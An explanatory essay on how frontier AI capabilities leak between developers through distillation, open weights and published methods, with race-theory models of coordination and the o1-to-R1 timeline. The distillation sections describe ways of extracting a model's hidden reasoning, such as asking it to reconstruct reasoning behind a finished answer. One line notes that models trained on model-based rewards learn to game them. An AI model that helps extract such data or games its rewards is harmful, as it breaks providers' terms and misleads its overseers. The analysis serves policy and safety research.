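# Copying of frontier AI models, 2024–2026, and what it shows about leakage and cooperation

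## How one AI developer copies another's capability

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Between 2024 and 2026, companies a few months behind the frontier repeatedly caught up. The leading companies were mostly American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google), and the followers that drew the most attention were Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba). A follower could read published research, download models that other companies had released openly, or use distillation, which means collecting a leading model's answers and training its own model on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used distillation on Anthropic's model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

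Most claims of this kind come from the companies that say rivals copied them or from the US government, and outsiders have checked few of them. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the American charges and replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The dispute matters beyond commercial advantage. A developer that expects to lose its lead may hide more of its work or rush to the next model, but it may also see a reason to reach an agreement with the rival, and governments face a similar choice.

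### Training and access

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine those probabilities, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights on a vast body of text until the model predicts the next token well, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Post-training then shapes how the model performs tasks, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. The two methods can alternate. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January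 2025, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1, describes part of this sequence.

A developer can publish a finished model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send prompts and receive answers without getting the weights.

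### Five channels of leakage

Leakage is any flow of a developer's capability to its rivals, and it has five main channels: open weights, theft of weights, model outputs, published methods and staff moves. The channels differ a good deal in what the rival receives.

A rival that downloads a model's open weights has the model itself. It can run the model at full strength the same day, train it further for its own purposes, or read the exact probability the model gives to every token. A rival that steals weights can do the same. One public case came close to theft. The mailing-list post *Phrase Of The Week* cites an Ars Technica report that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and that researchers at Stanford built a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning shortly afterwards.

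A model's outputs reveal only some of its behaviour. The rival sees only how the model responds to the prompts it sends, and a student model trained on those answers may not generalise to other prompts. How much of the original's capability can be copied this way is disputed. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper about defences, says that an API customer can reproduce "a substantial fraction" of what a frontier model can do, for far less than the developer spent on training it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Asia Times that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The two claims are compatible, and neither includes a figure.

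Published methods and staff moves give a rival know-how, but the rival must still build its own model, which may match or beat the original without being a copy of it. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is unusually detailed, giving the rule for computing rewards, the learning rate, the number of attempts per question (16) and the length of the main experimental run (10,400 steps). It also describes two approaches that failed, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes, which saves readers the computing needed to discover those failures themselves. Engineers who change employers carry the same kind of knowledge, including details that were never published.

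In practice, developers combine these channels. A developer distilling a stronger model starts with a pretrained model, often someone else's open-weight one, then applies published training methods and trains it on the stronger model's outputs. This kind of distillation shortens post-training but still requires a pretrained model.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on an idea from Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A large network (the teacher) is trained first, and then a smaller one that takes less computation to run (the student) is trained to behave like it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean recognized that the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong labels contain part of its knowledge. For example, an image classifier gives a picture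 of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of it being a carrot. The student can learn from these probabilities that cars resemble trucks, which it can't learn from the correct label, "BMW", alone.

The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one label, so that the informative remainder barely affects training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened the probabilities with a parameter that they called temperature:

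$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score (logit) for label $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The sum in the denominator runs over all labels $j$. Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.67% and 0.0045%. At $T=5$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but the probability for garbage truck, which reflects its resemblance to a BMW, is now large enough to train on.

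Training then runs as follows. The developer feeds an example to the teacher and records its softened probabilities $p_i$. The same example goes to the student, which produces its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap, and where the correct label $y$ is known, adds a second term that rewards the student for getting it right. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

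$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log q_y^{(1)}$$

The superscripts show the temperature at which each probability is computed. The first term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every label. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correct labels. In the paper's experiments, a low $\lambda$ generally gave the best results. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of softening, which shrinks the training signal by about that much. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

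On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the examples used for distillation included no 3s. After a correction to one parameter, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

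### From probabilities to sampled text

A language model makes the same kind of choice each time it produces a token, but it chooses among tokens instead of labels. The 2015 method therefore applies directly if the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities. Customers of proprietary models generally can't see them. *SODA* (2026) describes this "black-box" situation, using GPT-5 and Claude as examples, as one in which the customer receives text but has no access to the scores or internal states.

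Machine translation had supplied the workaround years earlier. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted the student to match the teacher on whole sentences. For a source sentence $s$, that means minimising

$$-\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\,\log p(t \mid s)$$

where $t$ runs over every possible translation, $q$ is the teacher's probability for it and $p$ the student's. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible sentences. So they replaced it with a single term, $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$, in which $\hat{y}$ is one translation that the teacher rates as highly likely. The approximation looks crude, and they said so: such a sentence carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in their German experiments. It worked anyway. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. They also noted, in a footnote, that one could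 draw translations at random from the teacher instead, because the sum above is just the average of $-\log p$ over such draws. An API sells random draws from a model, so an API customer can estimate this objective without seeing a single probability.

The version now in common use is correspondingly plain. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets it out. The distiller writes queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$, sends each to the teacher, stores the responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and adjusts the student to minimise

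$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\!\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $r_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of response $i$, $r_i^{(<t)}$ is everything before it, $|r_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $P_S$ is the probability that the student assigns. In words: make each token of the teacher's answer more probable, given the question and the answer so far. This is ordinary fine-tuning, and the student's training code needs no change. Only the origin of the example answers is different.

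Sampled text carries less information than probabilities. With access to the teacher model's weights, a developer can get a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, which means more than 100,000 numbers for DeepSeek's recent models. The API returns only the sampled token. Distillers compensate by collecting more text, which is one reason the alleged campaigns run to millions of exchanges.

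Another weakness of training only on the teacher's text is that the student gets no practice with its own mistakes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that still needs only text from the teacher. The developer trains another model, the judge, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the judge misclassifies as the teacher's. The judge keeps training as the student improves.

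### One problem, three uses of a teacher

A rival can ask a teacher for answers, for reasoning or for grades. A problem that DeepSeek printed in its R1 paper shows how these differ. For a number $a$ greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

Squaring both sides twice gives $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$, whose four roots add up to zero. But squaring creates false solutions, so the correct answer is the only root that satisfies the original equation, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. For $a=3$ it is 1.

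A rival can train its own model, the student, to imitate another model's answers. It sends the other model the problem, receives the final formula and perhaps a line of explanation, and adds the pair to its fine-tuning data. Training makes the student more likely to give that formula when asked that question. From many thousands of pairs, the student can learn facts, formats and style. But for a problem like this one, the pairs do little to help it solve the next equation, because they leave out the difficult reasoning that led to the answer.

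**Reasoning traces to imitate.** A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Here a good trace might introduce $y=\sqrt{a+x}$, derive $y^2 - x^2 = x + y$ and hence $y = x+1$, reduce the problem to $x^2 + x + 1 - a = 0$, and discard the negative root because a square root cannot be negative. A student model trained on this text gets a signal at every step, including the one that discards the negative root. DeepSeek did this with its own model by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models (from Alibaba and Meta) on R1's 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter student made this way did better on competition mathematics than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

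Because reasoning traces are so valuable for training, companies that sell reasoning models typically show users less than the full trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include the companies that complain of copying, lists ways around this. A distiller can tell the model to show its reasoning on hard problems, or give it a draft chain of reasoning and ask for criticism. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The result is a reconstruction, which may differ from the hidden trace. That hardly matters for training if the steps are sound, and in mathematics a distiller can at least discard the traces that end in a wrong answer.

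**Grades as a reward.** Here the student writes the solutions and the teacher marks them. DeepSeek's published algorithm, called GRPO, has the student attempt the same problem several times and computes for each attempt $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $G$ the number of attempts, and std their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. Suppose the student tries the equation four times and the teacher marks the attempts out of ten. One solution finds the single root and says why the others fail (9). Two reach the fourth-degree equation and add up all its roots (3 each). The last goes wrong at the first squaring (1). The mean is 4, the standard deviation 3, and the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.

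The rival doesn't need a teacher for this problem, because a short program can compare the final formula with the known answer. The program would give 1, 0, 0, 0 and treat the three failures alike. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards of this kind, for correctness and format, to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. A teacher is useful as a grader when partial credit helps, or when no program can check the work, such as an essay, a proof or a software design. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading. DeepSeek kept model-based rewards out of R1's reasoning tasks, however, because over long training a model tends to find text that scores well without being good.

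Imitation also has a ceiling that training on grades lacks, because the imitation loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher. A student trained on grades can keep improving as long as the grader can tell better work from worse. Anthropic mentions that a rival can also take the problems themselves, tens of thousands of which can feed a reinforcement learning run.

### Ordinary practice and unauthorized distillation

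Inside a company nobody finds any of this objectionable. Anthropic, in the same post that accuses its rivals, says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Small models answer faster, cost less to run and can fit on a phone. Developers also use distillation to merge models. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming and then distilled more than ten of them into one student, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. The student writes its own text, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist at every token, by minimising

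$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

in which $\pi_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{E_i}$ the $i$-th of $N$ specialists, $w_i$ the importance of that specialist, and $D_{KL}$ a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. DeepSeek compares them over the whole vocabulary, having found that cheaper estimates made training unstable. It can do so because it holds every teacher's weights. A rival working through an API could not run this procedure.

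The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorized when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence on an open model. Accusers call unauthorized distillation "adversarial", "illicit" or an "attack". In each case, their main charge is that the distiller broke the teacher model's terms of use, often through accounts that hid its identity. The Forum concedes that every method on its list also has innocent uses, which makes detection hard. The American agencies that accused Chinese developers in September 2026 also called distillation itself "legitimate and useful", in an advisory that ITPro quotes. A breach of terms does not amount to theft in law. LawAI, a legal research group, judges that a trade-secret claim over distillation as the companies describe it would be very unlikely to succeed under current American law.

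The companies also object to distillation on safety grounds. A distiller who wants a model to code well collects the teacher's answers about coding. These data contain few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests, so the student learns to code but learns little about refusing. This is plausible, but it describes the student only before its developer adds safety training. DeepSeek, for example, reports training a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 labelled examples, though this doesn't show how well such measures work.

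The dispute also touches American trade policy. Chip export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits the computing power Chinese developers can use to train and run models. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that distillation gives Chinese developers another way to regain the advantage the controls are meant to protect. This is right in a simple physical sense, because the teacher's answers are computed on the teacher's chips and the distiller buys only the text. Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. That is much more true of training the student, especially with reinforcement learning, than of collecting the answers.

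## What theory says rivals do when capabilities leak

Leaks of a developer's model outputs, methods or weights to its rivals shorten its lead. There are three main predictions about what happens next: rivals may agree to slow down together, the leader may close the leaks and use its remaining lead to work on safety, or everyone may speed up. Most of the reasoning behind these predictions predates 2024 and concerns races between states or laboratories rather than distillation, so applying it to the copying of language models requires some care.

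### Coordination, secrecy or faster racing

The case for coordination starts from the idea that a developer spends heavily on a new model because nobody else can offer it for a while. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes an economic argument, dating back to Joseph Schumpeter, that a firm earns less from its ideas, and so has less reason to invest, if it can't keep them to itself. He adds that copying takes time and effort, which usually gives the originator a short monopoly even without legal protection. Leaks shorten that monopoly, so rushing to the next model is less profitable. They also make it dangerous for the leader to pause alone, because a rival would soon catch up. On this view, the leader will want to pause only if its rivals do too.

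*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Neither quoted remark mentions copying. The full argument for coordination combines their support for a pause that every competitor joins with the economists' point about the falling value of a lead.

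Advocates of secrecy think a leader can stop most leaks. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to decide military competition between states. He also argues that security can't wait until the weights are more valuable, because the companies are already developing the algorithms that matter.

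Aschenbrenner's concern here is espionage. Bostrom argues that only a developer with a large lead can accept a handicap for the sake of safety, such as a system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and still stay in front. Even then, the leader must choose to be cautious. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry that Aschenbrenner describes.

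Bostrom also argues that leaks lead to racing. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the frontier. Suppose a team needs six more months to make an otherwise finished system controllable. In a close race, taking those months may hand the lead to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

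Bostrom was writing about developers who publish voluntarily, and publication can pass on much more than distillation does. He also thought that early openness might do little to make the final race closer, because information released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then even without the release.

### Races with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

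A working system is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's system works, a losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the winner. At $e=0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the follower must cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect $(1-e)s$. It gives up the chase when

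$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses safety equal to $\Delta/e$ or 1, whichever is smaller. This result is the clearest formal support for both secrecy and racing. A leak that halves the gap $\Delta$ also halves the leader's safety, unless $\Delta$ was greater than $e$ before the leak.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster. With $\mu=1.5$, enmity at its maximum and all capabilities known, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 52% chance of disaster for two teams and 75% for five. Knowledge also raises the risk. For two teams, the chance is 50% if each knows only its own capability, and 25% if neither knows even that. Distillation lets a team acquire a rival's abilities, which is different from learning how good the rival is. In this model, acquiring those abilities means a smaller $\Delta$.

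In Armstrong's model the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states have performance levels $k_1$ and $k_2$, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. If the first state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when $m=1$ and 98% when $m=20$. Risk generally rises with $m$, because when $m$ is high a state can greatly improve its odds by giving up a little safety.

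In this model, states that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, and states that discover a narrow one cut corners. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition only when $m$ is above about 6. They illustrate the narrow gap with the space race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritize a delayed American satellite project, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Their public-information case also covers espionage so effective that nobody can keep a secret, but the spies reveal only how advanced a rival is. A leak that also transferred capability would push states towards the narrow gap, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

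A close race is sometimes the safer one, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that learn more about a risky technology over time and decide when to deploy it. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so leaks that help it do so add to the danger. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it may gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to being behind.

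All three race models end with one prize, which the winner keeps. Leaks before the finish narrow the gap between rivals without making the prize smaller. The coordination argument applies when a company releases one model after another and rivals copy each within months, so that every leak reduces what the company earns by being first. Much of the disagreement between the two predictions therefore depends on whether developers believe they are selling a series of products or approaching a single decisive breakthrough. Someone who expects superintelligence to settle military competition, as Aschenbrenner does, has little reason to slow down just because rivals will copy this year's model.

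### A lead of eight months or four

An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. The leader is eight months ahead of its only rival without leaks and four months ahead with them. Each month ahead is worth $100 million to the leader, and each month behind costs it the same amount. An important piece of safety work requires a six-month pause in development, the period in Bostrom's example, and is worth nothing if left half-finished. The leader values the finished work at $700 million in avoided losses, but only if it is still ahead when the pause ends, because the work comes too late if the rival has already overtaken it with an unsafe system.

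| | Eight-month lead (no leaks) | Four-month lead (leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | $800 million | $400 million |
| Longest pause alone without falling behind | 8 months | 4 months |
| Leader pauses alone for six months | 2 months ahead: 200 + 700 = $900 million | 2 months behind: −$200 million |
| Both pause for six months | 800 + 700 = $1,500 million | 400 + 700 = $1,100 million |
| Gain from a joint pause over the leader's best choice alone | $600 million | $700 million |

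Leaks halve the reward for being first. They also change what the leader does without an agreement. With an eight-month lead, it earns more by pausing alone to do safety work ($900 million) than by carrying on ($800 million), so it pauses. With a four-month lead, it carries on. Advocates of secrecy and those who expect racing both predict this change. Leaks also raise the value of a joint pause from $600 million to $700 million, as the case for coordination requires.

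That last result depends on how much the safety work is worth. If it were worth only $500 million, even the eight-month leader would skip it without an agreement, and the gain from a joint pause would be $500 million with or without leaks. In this example, leaks make an agreement more valuable only to a leader that would otherwise have done the work by itself.

The rule from Armstrong and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If each month of lead counts as 0.1 on their capability scale and enmity is 1, cutting the lead from eight months to four lowers the leader's chosen safety level from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 brings the safety level back to 0.8, so in their model better relations can offset the safety lost when leaks shorten the lead.

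The example probably exaggerates the danger of pausing alone. It assumes that the follower keeps the same speed after catching up, but a follower that depends on the leader's answers would then have nothing better to copy. If it advanced at half its former speed from then on, it would be one month ahead at the end of the leader's six-month pause, instead of two. If it couldn't advance at all, the two would be level.

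### When a joint pause can hold

A joint pause can be worth having and still collapse, because each side may do better by breaking it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what society can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

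Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose that the firms start level at the safety limit and that beyond it the disaster risk per unit of time is a constant $\lambda$. If both keep pace with safety, the value of a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current profit, is $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$, where $r$ is the rate at which it discounts the future. If both race, the value is $1/(r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda)$. Comparing the two, restraint is better for both when

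$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Below this level, the firms can't sustain joint restraint permanently. Above a second level, $(1-g)\alpha$, constant racing can't be sustained either, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Between the two levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and what each firm does depends on how it expects the other to respond. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's settings, with $g=0.5$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the two levels are 0.5 and 1.

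Their model doesn't include leakage, but it is easy to add. If a firm advances by one unit while its rival stands still, the logarithm of its profit rises by $\alpha$. If the rival copies the advance at once, the rise is only $\alpha-\beta$, which in the setting above is 1 instead of 2. Copying would therefore reduce the reward for racing by $\beta$, and a firm would gain less by breaking a joint pause.

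Secrecy has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that breaks the pause can then build a lead before its rival notices. If the agreed speed is half the maximum, six hidden months yield a three-month advantage. In the middle range of risk, with a cap on how high the danger can rise, a joint pause holds only if the hidden period is short enough. At high risk, it can hold however long that period is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

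A company could protect its methods while still letting others see how much progress it has made. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track their internal progress. Bostrom also distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about code and algorithms. So closing leaks need not conflict with agreeing on the pace of development, though hiding unreleased models altogether would.

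Trust matters as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* models a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can't start again and may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, either stopping at once or racing to the end can be an equilibrium. Faster detection can make early stopping harder to sustain at first, because each firm would rather see the other stop first.

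### Leakage in one direction

According to the coordination argument, restraint must be mutual, but the copying that American companies complain of is mainly done by followers to leaders. A follower that can buy its rival's answers through an API gets much of the benefit without offering anything in return. In the example, suppose the follower's commercial gains and losses mirror the leader's. It loses $400 million by being four months behind, whether both firms race or both pause, so a joint pause helps it only by making a disaster less likely. If it can persuade the leader to pause alone, it ends up $200 million ahead.

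*Cooperating against Catastrophe* formally supports this objection. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and the two slow down together only once they are level. If the follower slowed down earlier, the leader would be less inclined to wait because the wait would be longer. Copying may shorten the wait, but it doesn't give a follower that is still behind a reason to slow down.

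The leader can still offer the follower continued access. If the leader could close the leaks, the follower would fall from four months behind to eight, at a cost of another $400 million, so the two might trade technology for restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade of this kind, in which most states accepted limits on weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. But the leader's threat to cut off access is credible only if it can close the leaks. A leader that can do so can also regain the eight-month lead that would let it pause alone, so it needs the agreement less.

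A follower may have other reasons to cooperate that don't depend on copying. A disaster would hurt the follower too, so if it takes the danger seriously, it has its own reason to bargain. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) outlines how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Such threats could hold back a follower that has no commercial reason to slow down.

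Capabilities also flow, to some extent, from followers to leaders. DeepSeek published R1 openly, and China has made a distillation accusation of its own. If the leaders rely on Chinese work, followers could also withhold some access. But their bargaining position would probably be weaker, since a follower has no lead for others to take away.

### Observations that would favour each prediction

The prediction that rivals will coordinate would gain support if they agreed to limit the pace of training or release and could check each other's compliance. The agreement would be evidence about leakage only if it included a developer that others accuse of copying, or its government, and if the leader said it was joining partly because it couldn't keep its lead. A slowdown after an accident wouldn't count, because fear of another accident could explain it just as well. The proposals that company leaders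 made in 2026 to slow development wouldn't count either, unless followers also accepted binding limits.

Shared detection is a different kind of cooperation. Companies that exchange information about suspicious accounts to block copiers are trying to preserve their lead, and they can do so without slowing down. Shared detection is therefore better evidence for the secrecy prediction, along with hidden reasoning traces, restricted access, stronger security and export controls. But the secrecy prediction also requires the leader to use the time it gains. Longer testing or a delayed release after the leaks close would support it. If the leader closes its leaks but releases models as fast as before, secrecy has protected only its business.

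Signs of racing would be more frequent releases, less testing, or a sudden increase in spending after a company learns that a rival has copied it. Companies also hurry when nobody copies them, so the change would have to be larger than ordinary competition explains. The follower's conduct is also evidence. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that safety depends on the gap between rivals, the danger should be greatest when they are level. If Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are right about very hostile rivals, a capable follower should take its greatest risks when it is a little behind and become more careful once it catches up.

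## 2024 to January 2025: from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics, and DeepSeek published its weights and much of its training method. No earlier case of one developer catching up with another had drawn so much attention, and within days it led to an accusation of copying.

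### Blocked accounts and a copied model

OpenAI tightened access to its models before o1 appeared. In June 2024 it told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. It had never officially offered its services there, but developers reached them through proxies and servers abroad, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the block as enforcement of an existing policy. OpenAI had applied that policy only lightly until then, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in the newsletter issue *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, quickly invited the affected customers to switch to their models.

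The block made copying harder, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to copying. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that the company gave no specific reason, and the policy also covered countries such as Cuba and Syria, which had no leading AI developers. The block did not cut DeepSeek off completely, since DeepSeek later used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as a judge when it tested R1. It found o1 harder to reach from mainland China and took o1's test scores from OpenAI's reports.

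A few weeks before OpenAI's notice, an American team copied a Chinese model. In late May 2024 the team, which included two Stanford undergraduates, released Llama 3-V, a model that handles images and text. Other developers soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The code was the same apart from formatting and renamed variables, and Llama 3-V used special symbols that the MiniCPM team had invented.

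The MiniCPM team found stronger evidence in Llama 3-V's behaviour and described it in a Hugging Face discussion titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*. The team had trained its model to read characters written on bamboo more than 2,200 years ago, using images it had scanned and labelled itself and never released. On 1,000 such images, MiniCPM and Llama 3-V gave identical answers 87% of the time, while no other pair of models in the test ever agreed. MiniCPM made 194 errors, and 182 of them overlapped with Llama 3-V's. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that ModelBest confirmed the match on 2 June.

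The students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) describes how Chinese state media used the affair to disparage American research. The leak came through downloadable open weights, and the students' offence was to present the work as their own. The case also gives a standard for judging later accusations, because Llama 3-V had an ability that depended on unpublished data and repeated the original's mistakes. Nobody published comparable evidence about R1 in January 2025.

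### What OpenAI hid and what it revealed

OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to make better use of its reasoning trace. The gain was largest on problems with definite answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems on a single attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. o1-preview, the early version available to customers in September, solved 44.6%.

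OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) printed a few complete reasoning traces as examples but announced that users would see only a summary written by the model. It gave user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the traces as reasons. OpenAI argued that a trace can reveal a model's intention to manipulate a user only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make its trace look acceptable. It therefore wanted to leave the traces unaltered, and it didn't want to show users traces that might be objectionable. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* called it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

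OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, an early example of the secrecy that theory predicts. In its announcement of o1, it gave competition as one motive but didn't say how much that mattered. The announcement also helped rivals by disclosing that reinforcement learning had produced the improvement and by including graphs that showed o1's accuracy rising with more training and more computing time per answer. Competitors still had to work out the algorithm, but they now knew that the approach worked.

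### How long the lead lasted

Several reasoning models appeared between o1-preview and R1.

| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview | Days before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 130 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 53 |
| o1, full version | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 46 |
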